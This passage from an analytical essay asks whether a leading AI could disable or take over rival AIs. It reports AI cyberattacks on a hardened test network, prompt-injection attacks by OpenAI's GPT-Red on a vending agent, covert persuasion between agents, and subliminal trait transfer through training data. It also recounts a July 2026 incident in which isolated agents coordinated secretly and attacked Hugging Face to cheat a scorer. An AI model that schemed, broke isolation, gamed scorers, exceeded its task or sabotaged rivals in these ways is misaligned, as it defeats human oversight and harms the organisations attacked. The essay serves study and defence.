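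In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson applies this to later generations of AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that ideally we would prove that an AI and all its successors would always have benign values. Hanson thinks it would be much easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and to enforce those contracts.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a more recent and formal version of the legal case. They argue that under present law, people and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, although the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AIs the basic private rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. A right to be free from needless harm, which some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict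 because it wouldn't let the two sides trade. With economic rights, people and AIs could make many small exchanges over a long time, so each would have something to lose from a war.

Suppose there are again 15 units of resources, and an AI that tries to seize them gets everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If its chance of success is *q*, the attempt yields 15*q* units on average. If the law lets the AI own nothing, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If it already owns 5 units, it should try only if *q* is above one third.

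*The case for AI property rights* makes the same point about a paperclip-making AI, which could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. A revolt would endanger the legal system that protects its savings. The essay accepts that some aims, such as hurting people as an end in itself, would lead to revolt anyway.

The legal argument fails because property rules restrain an AI only while it expects to lose by breaking them. By the same arithmetic, an AI that owns 5 units and has a 90% chance of seizing the rest can expect to end up with 13.5 on average if it tries, and no contract changes that. One of Hanson's readers objected that ownership is only a social convention, and Wu cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo's point that sufficiently powerful AIs would have no incentive to obey human law. Law among AIs therefore works like a standing alliance against whoever breaks it, and it needs the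 same early warning and commitment as the ten specialists did.

AIs could also respect one another's property rights without respecting those of people. European settlers enforced land titles among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Hanson's hope depends on AIs finding it too difficult or risky to single out human owners. That seems more plausible if people and AIs own shares in the same companies than if AIs trade mostly with one another.

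AIs also might not need law at all. The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, points out that general rules help people because they forget things, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Two AIs might negotiate each case separately in the time it takes a person to read a statute, and a weak party would then lose the protection of fixed rules.

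### Computer attack and defence

Alliances, bargains and laws give little protection if the leader can disable everyone else before they react. Millidge considers a cyberattack the quickest way to do this. An AGI that had broken into a rival laboratory's computers could delete the laboratory's models, or plant small errors in its training code that would slow its work for months without anyone noticing. Gaining political influence or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long for a leader that is a few months ahead.

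The latest evidence of what AI attackers can do comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong protections and no deliberate way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a model started on a computer that could reach the network, but had no password for it. The model had to obtain a protected version of the administrator's password for the research systems, and received no guidance beyond this goal.

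*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. At the typical price, attacking a thousand similar networks at once would cost $168,000. The models worked out new techniques by running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

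The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the models available to the public. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team or defending AI was watching it. Zorz reports that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, so it differed from what most companies run.

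The absence of defenders in AISI's test matters most. If an attack took ten steps and defenders had a 20% chance of noticing each one, only about 11% of attacks would get through unnoticed, even if the attacker never failed at a step. A 15-hour attack gives defenders time to disconnect a machine if something alerts them. The test can't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against a network guarded by another copy of itself.

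In AISI's tests, OpenAI's models went from never solving the network to always solving it, with no partial success in between. A modest lead in general ability could therefore become a complete lead in a particular kind of attack, at least until rivals release their next models. AISI didn't test other companies' models, which may already have the same ability.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models for this purpose. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reviews the public record of the results as of 2 November. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the record listed 5,276 flaws. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the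 software's maintainers.

The true number of fixes is higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 flaws with a published fix, including cases where the maintainers never replied to the report. The public record also leaves out any flaws that large firms such as Microsoft find and fix privately in their own products. Still, 629 is only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard lists as reported.

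The gap between findings and fixes has been growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 new findings between early September and early November, but only 15 more fixes on the public record. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and has a reason to be critical, but its counts match Anthropic's. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Many unfixed flaws may therefore be of little use to an attacker, although an AGI might be able to combine minor ones that human criminals ignore.

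Checking reported flaws is a large part of the problem. When a maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports, 19 turned out not to be security flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, because it didn't have enough people.

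An attacker can act on a possible software flaw more easily than a defender can. The attacker can test the flaw by trying to exploit it, and a false alarm wastes only one attempt. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, fix it without breaking the program for its users, and get everyone to install the new version.

AI may eventually repair software flaws as well, but it was not yet reliable at this earlier in 2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program worked. The researchers, who work for the password company 1Password, tested a small sample of flaws chosen to be difficult. They still think AI can help to repair software at scale if skilled engineers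 supervise it closely.

Companies with money and staff are already benefiting. Anthropic reports that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. If this continues, large firms' specialised systems will be hard to attack, while those that rely on software maintained by volunteers may stay exposed. A leader absorbing its rivals one at a time would presumably start with the exposed ones.

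### Which side has the advantage?

Millidge thinks that cybersecurity generally favours defence, especially once defenders have AI security engineers. But he suspects that a superintelligence that had finished improving itself would be extremely good at attack. Both can be true if the balance depends on how far ahead the attacker is. Defence may succeed against an attacker three months ahead but fail against one several generations ahead.

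A network can remain vulnerable even after its defenders fix most of its flaws. Suppose a network has 20 usable flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each, which gives the attacker an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the defenders fix 15 of the flaws, that chance falls only to 41%. A more capable attacker, with a 40% chance of finding each flaw, would still have a 92% chance of finding at least one of the remaining five. Against a much stronger attacker, defenders therefore have to do more than fix known flaws. They also have to detect intruders and limit how much of the network they can reach.

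Owners of specialised systems can also prepare for an attack that succeeds. They can keep an offline copy of each system's weights, so that deleting the running version does no permanent damage. They can run the most important systems on separate networks with different software, though this helps less if the systems come from the same base model, because they may share its weaknesses.

Millidge expects the balance between offence and defence to be just as uncertain for other kinds of attack, such as a biological weapon used against the staff of competing laboratories. The attacker would have to prepare in secret, while the defenders could work openly and would have AIs only slightly weaker than the attacker's. But nobody knows whether a defence would be easier to make than the weapon.

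He also points out that defences that stop a hostile AGI from disabling other systems would stop a well-meaning one from disabling dangerous rivals. Strong defences therefore make a world of many AIs more likely, including some that people would not want.

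## Can one AI manipulate or take over others?

A general system that can control a specialist doesn't need to outperform it. Building a fraud detector as good as a bank's might take years' worth of private records, but a system that controlled the bank's detector could use its abilities without having those records. The attacker gains more by capturing a more capable specialist. In the earlier example of a leader with strength 5 facing ten specialists with strength 1 each, capturing three at once would give the leader a combined strength of 8 against the remaining specialists' 7 before any fight began.

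A general system needn't control a specialist for long. It may be enough for a security system to ignore one intrusion, or for one member of an alliance to stay out of one fight. The general system could gain control by breaking into the computer that runs the specialist, or by influencing the specialist through its normal inputs.

| Channel | What goes in | What changes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
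| Text the specialist reads | An instruction hidden in an email, web page or file | What the specialist does in that session | The specialist ignores instructions from outsiders, or reads no instructions at all |
| Argument | Claims and reasons from another agent | The specialist's answer or decision | The specialist can check the claims, or has had training against persuasion |
| Training data | Examples that the general system wrote | The specialist's weights, and so all its later work | The owner's tests catch the change, or the trait doesn't carry over |
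| Position | Tasks and background information | What the specialist works on and what it knows | The specialist has another source of information, or its owner replaces the coordinator |

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

A prompt injection is text that someone puts where an AI will read it, worded so that the AI treats it as an instruction. It can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it has to work on as one stream of text, and has to learn which parts to obey. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an email may instead follow instructions written in the email. Researchers call this an indirect injection. In a direct injection, the user tries to override rules set by the company that runs the system.

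AI systems can already manipulate or take over one another very well. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defending models earned them for resisting and finishing their original tasks, so progress on either side forced the other to improve. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on GPT-5.1 in scenarios rebuilt from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

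It also attacked a working agent, which the company Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then got the real agent to do three things:

- It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.
- It ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered that for $0.50 too.
- It cancelled another customer's order.

The stakes were tiny, but one AI did make another company's agent act against the interests of the people it served.

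GPT-Red is itself a specialist. It got a coding agent to leak private data in more of ten test scenarios than GPT-5.5, a general model that had only been told to attack. A general system trying to manipulate others might therefore do better to build a specialist, if it could keep that specialist obedient.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections worked more often, with an average success rate of 3.77% per attempt, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The article warns that this rate measures success in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

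An attacker can also improve its chances by trying repeatedly. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a desktop computer without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the breach rate would have passed 78.6% after about eight attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some situations were easy to exploit while others resisted every attempt.

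### Are stronger models harder to fool?

Newer models are much harder to manipulate with injected text than older ones. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *Prompt Injection Robustness* (a set of notes on Anthropic's results), and a SecurityWeek report on Google's results. The attacks differ from test to test, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

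| Test | Earlier model | Attacks that succeeded | Later model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect attacks, per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Desktop use, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% |
| Web browsing, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% |
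| Email, an attack that adapts to failures | Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% |

The benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used 1,810 attacks chosen from public competitions. The version of Astra tested had its safeguards on.

If this continues, the specialists most worth capturing might also be the hardest for a general system to fool. But general capability doesn't seem to be the main cause of this resistance, because within one generation the more capable model was sometimes easier to attack. Attacks on desktop use succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0% against the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In web browsing, they succeeded 80% of the time against Opus and 55% against Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which is less capable than Sol, failed slightly less often, at 2.94%.

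Claude Mythos 5 also had mixed results. Anthropic reported its best score yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but scores between those of two earlier models on coding and computer use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for putting such declines under a reassuring headline.

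Training a model against attacks probably protects it more than greater capability does. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. After OpenAI trained later models against this attack, it worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

This puts specialised systems built on old or cheap models at a disadvantage, because their owners may never pay for such training. It also gives a new attacker an advantage until defenders have been trained on its attacks. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, and the big improvement in resistance came with the first model OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's output. A hostile general system wouldn't share its attacks for others to train on.

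Some resistance carries over to unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI found that Astra resisted attackers held out of its training better than earlier models did. However, those attackers all came from within OpenAI, and they were trying to get harmful help from the model rather than redirect it through injected text. Nobody has tested a leading model against an attacker several generations ahead of it.

### Argument between agents

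Persuasion is harder to filter out than an injected instruction, because honest agents also send one another arguments. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, studied groups of language models that exchange messages over several rounds and revise their answers before settling on a joint one. They used reinforcement learning and planning to train one member to work secretly towards a different result, and tested it in a debate and in a game where the agents had to agree on a number.

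The insider was more effective than earlier AI persuaders and harder to detect. It also worked on models it hadn't trained against, in larger groups and on new sets of questions. Existing defences for groups with faulty or dishonest members didn't stop it. But most of the effect disappeared when Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents on records of these attacks.

Training against persuasion doesn't help every model. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six models to give false answers about general facts, medicine and social stereotypes. After training, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of the time, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. Llama models stayed below 14%, even after training on their own failures. How easily a specialised system can be persuaded may therefore depend largely on its base model.

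*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research in which larger models and models trained to reason were harder to persuade.

Persuading others and resisting persuasion are different skills. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that the most effective persuaders it tested, Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to persuade. DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed its stated beliefs but was only an average persuader. These models are old and mostly small, so the pattern may not hold in late 2026. If it does, a persuasive general system might be open to persuasion by the specialists it tries to persuade.

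A specialised AI system has to be able to revise its conclusions. A medical system, for example, must update its diagnosis when another agent sends it a new test result. Specialised systems therefore need to accept good arguments and reject bad ones, which is easiest when they can check the arguments themselves. A program that verifies mathematical proofs accepts a proof only if each step follows, so persuasive wording has no effect. A system that negotiates contracts has no comparable check and must judge whether the other side is telling the truth.

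Most of these experiments measure a model's stated beliefs or the answer a group settles on. Getting an agent to spend money or give up its own task is harder, and there is less evidence about it.

### Traits carried in training data

Training data can affect a specialist for longer than a message can, because training changes the specialist's weights. A general system that openly sells training examples could use them to pass on a trait the buyer didn't ask for. The buyer might notice the trait if the examples displayed it.

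But a trait can also pass through examples that don't display it, as the preference for an animal did in the experiment with strings of numbers. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. Nief and colleagues report that Cloud's group found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Another group later found it in Gemma-3-4B. Some student models also picked up the teacher's style and answered questions with cat puns.

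Cloud and colleagues found this mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same base model. A short calculation helps to explain why. Suppose that both start with the same weights and that training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. For any input, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's new outputs, its own weights shift by

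Δ_S = η·JᵀJ·Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two shifts is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η·‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never starts by moving away from the teacher, and it usually moves some way in the same direction. This holds whatever the training examples are about, but not if the two models start from different weights, because they then have different matrices and their outputs differ from the beginning.

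The calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size. A list of numbers may carry very little of the trait. Nief and colleagues had earlier found that the effect vanished when they retrained all the student's weights, which suggests that the amount carried is often very small. It is unclear whether their explanation also covers the GPT-4o results, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its customers' training runs work.

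A general system would therefore be unlikely to influence a specialist with a different base model through this channel. It would have to make the trait visible in the examples, where the buyer's filters might catch it. It would also have to wait for someone to train a new version of the specialist on its data and deploy it.

### Control through position

A coordinator that hands out the work may not need to deceive the specialists. Suppose a general system passes a bank's transactions to a fraud detector that never makes a mistake. The general system could still hide a theft by leaving out the fraudulent transaction. A coordinator could also divide a harmful project into parts that each look harmless and give each part to a different specialist.

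An AI can control even a system that can't read by choosing its inputs and deciding how its outputs are used. No message can persuade the chess engine Stockfish to play badly, but whoever runs it chooses which positions it analyses and whether to play the moves it suggests. A general system might also gain this control without an attack, since specialists often need something with broad abilities to divide up their work.

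Independent information is the main protection. If the coordinator in the example hid one transaction in every thousand, an auditor who checked 3,000 randomly chosen entries in the bank's ledger against the detector's records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing transaction. The auditor must be able to read the ledger without going through the coordinator.

Few studies have measured how readily AI agents take orders from other AIs. OpenAI put an agent in a simulated environment with a message board, where instructions from sources with no authority over the agent urged it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve access it shouldn't give. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra read the board and sometimes used it, but never followed the instructions.

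OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. The test is also weak evidence about a coordinator that the specialist's owner has put in charge. A specialist should normally obey such a coordinator, so it is harder to train the specialist to resist one.

### The July 2026 incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of AI agents directing and persuading one another. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company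 that hosts AI models and data.

No person told the agents to do this. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the permitted way, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could soon produce the right answers, but wrongly believed an automated scorer would check how they got those answers. Most aimed to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face.

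Cooperation spread quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read some of Hugging Face's files, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

One agent was especially influential because of its position. It inherited the notes of the agent that had started the board and had a much larger budget for its own run. It sent out hundreds of assignments, which METR estimates were about 10% of all those sent while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of its work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

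Agents also persuaded one another to act against their own interests. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers. One agent with most of its budget left worried about giving up its chance of success, but after others urged it on, it wrote "Sacrifice rational" and agreed. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. It apparently gave in after a recruiter reminded it of its promise and said the result would help hundreds of others.

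These cases show that assignments and persuasion can influence an AI agent, but neither explains most of the attack. METR had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned getting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. METR didn't check these labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used for most of its analysis, had taken part in the attack. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that most of the agents were already seeking what the attack seemed to offer.

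The agents were also nearly identical. About 95% were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were almost all GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. The incident therefore shows an aim spreading among similar agents with the same problem, not a stronger system controlling different ones. The leading coordinator stood out for its budget and notes but had no known advantage in ability. A system with a different task, such as a hospital's records assistant, would have had no use for the scorer's code.

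A few agents resisted. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But many agents noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. An alliance of specialists against a general system would depend on early warning, but METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

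Any agent could also post on the board under any name, a weakness that an outsider could have used. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them sent 429 signed messages. METR found a case in which an agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Shared base models

Similar systems are also easier for an outsider to manipulate all at once. Suppose a message has a 1% chance of working on any given model. If an attacker sends it to ten specialists built on unrelated models, it will capture none of them about 90% of the time, and hardly ever more than one. If all ten run on the same base model and respond alike, it will capture none of them 99% of the time and all ten 1% of the time. The average number captured is the same in both cases, but only the shared model makes a sudden takeover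 possible.

An attacker can improve these odds by practising in private, as GPT-Red did on its simulated vending agent. If it tries 300 different messages on its own copy of the shared model, it has a 95% chance of finding one that works, which it can then send to all ten specialists. With ten unrelated models, it would have to repeat the search for each, so variety makes an attack about ten times as much work in this example. Variety gives more protection if some of the models are private and the attacker can't get a copy to practise on.

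Real specialists lie somewhere in between. Two products with the same base model may have different further training, tools and instructions, so a message that works on one can fail on the other. Different models can also share a weakness. The insider that Ju and colleagues trained, for example, succeeded against models it had never encountered.

Variety doesn't help a group whose members are all easy to persuade. In a committee of five agents that decides by majority, an insider needs to win over two of the other four. If each has an independent 30% chance of giving in, the insider succeeds about 35% of the time, slightly more than the 30% against four copies that always respond alike. If the chance is 5%, the insider succeeds only 1.4% of the time against independent agents but still 5% of the time against copies.

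A captured agent could also pass the message on. If it contacts *c* other agents and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it captures *c·p* of them on average. As in Yudkowsky's reactor, growth depends on whether *c·p* is above 1. With 100 contacts and the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, each captured agent would capture 3.77 others, and the message would spread. With the failure rate of GPT-6 Astra, each would capture 0.21 others, and one initial capture would lead to about 1.27 captured agents in total, on average.

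A few outdated systems can undo that improvement. If a tenth of the contacts ran an old model that failed half the time and the rest ran Astra, each captured agent would capture 5.2 others, nearly all of them old models. This estimate assumes that a captured agent's messages would work as well as laboratory attacks and that nobody would intervene. It suggests that an owner's failure to update an old assistant could affect the population's safety more than how well the strongest members resist attack.

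An attacker who captures an agent can make it do only what it has permission to do. An assistant with read-only access to a company's accounts can leak information, but it can't send money. An injected instruction also leaves the agent's weights unchanged, so the owner can usually remove it by starting a fresh copy, unless the agent saved the instruction in its memory. A general system that captured many specialists this way would have to use them before their owners noticed.

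Prompt injection and argument don't work on narrow systems that read no instructions. If half of a captured agent's contacts were programs like the chess engine Stockfish, the agent would capture half as many others. An attacker could still mislead such programs with false data, for example by feeding wrong measurements to a weather model. The programs can't read warnings either, so their owners would have to notice the attack and respond.
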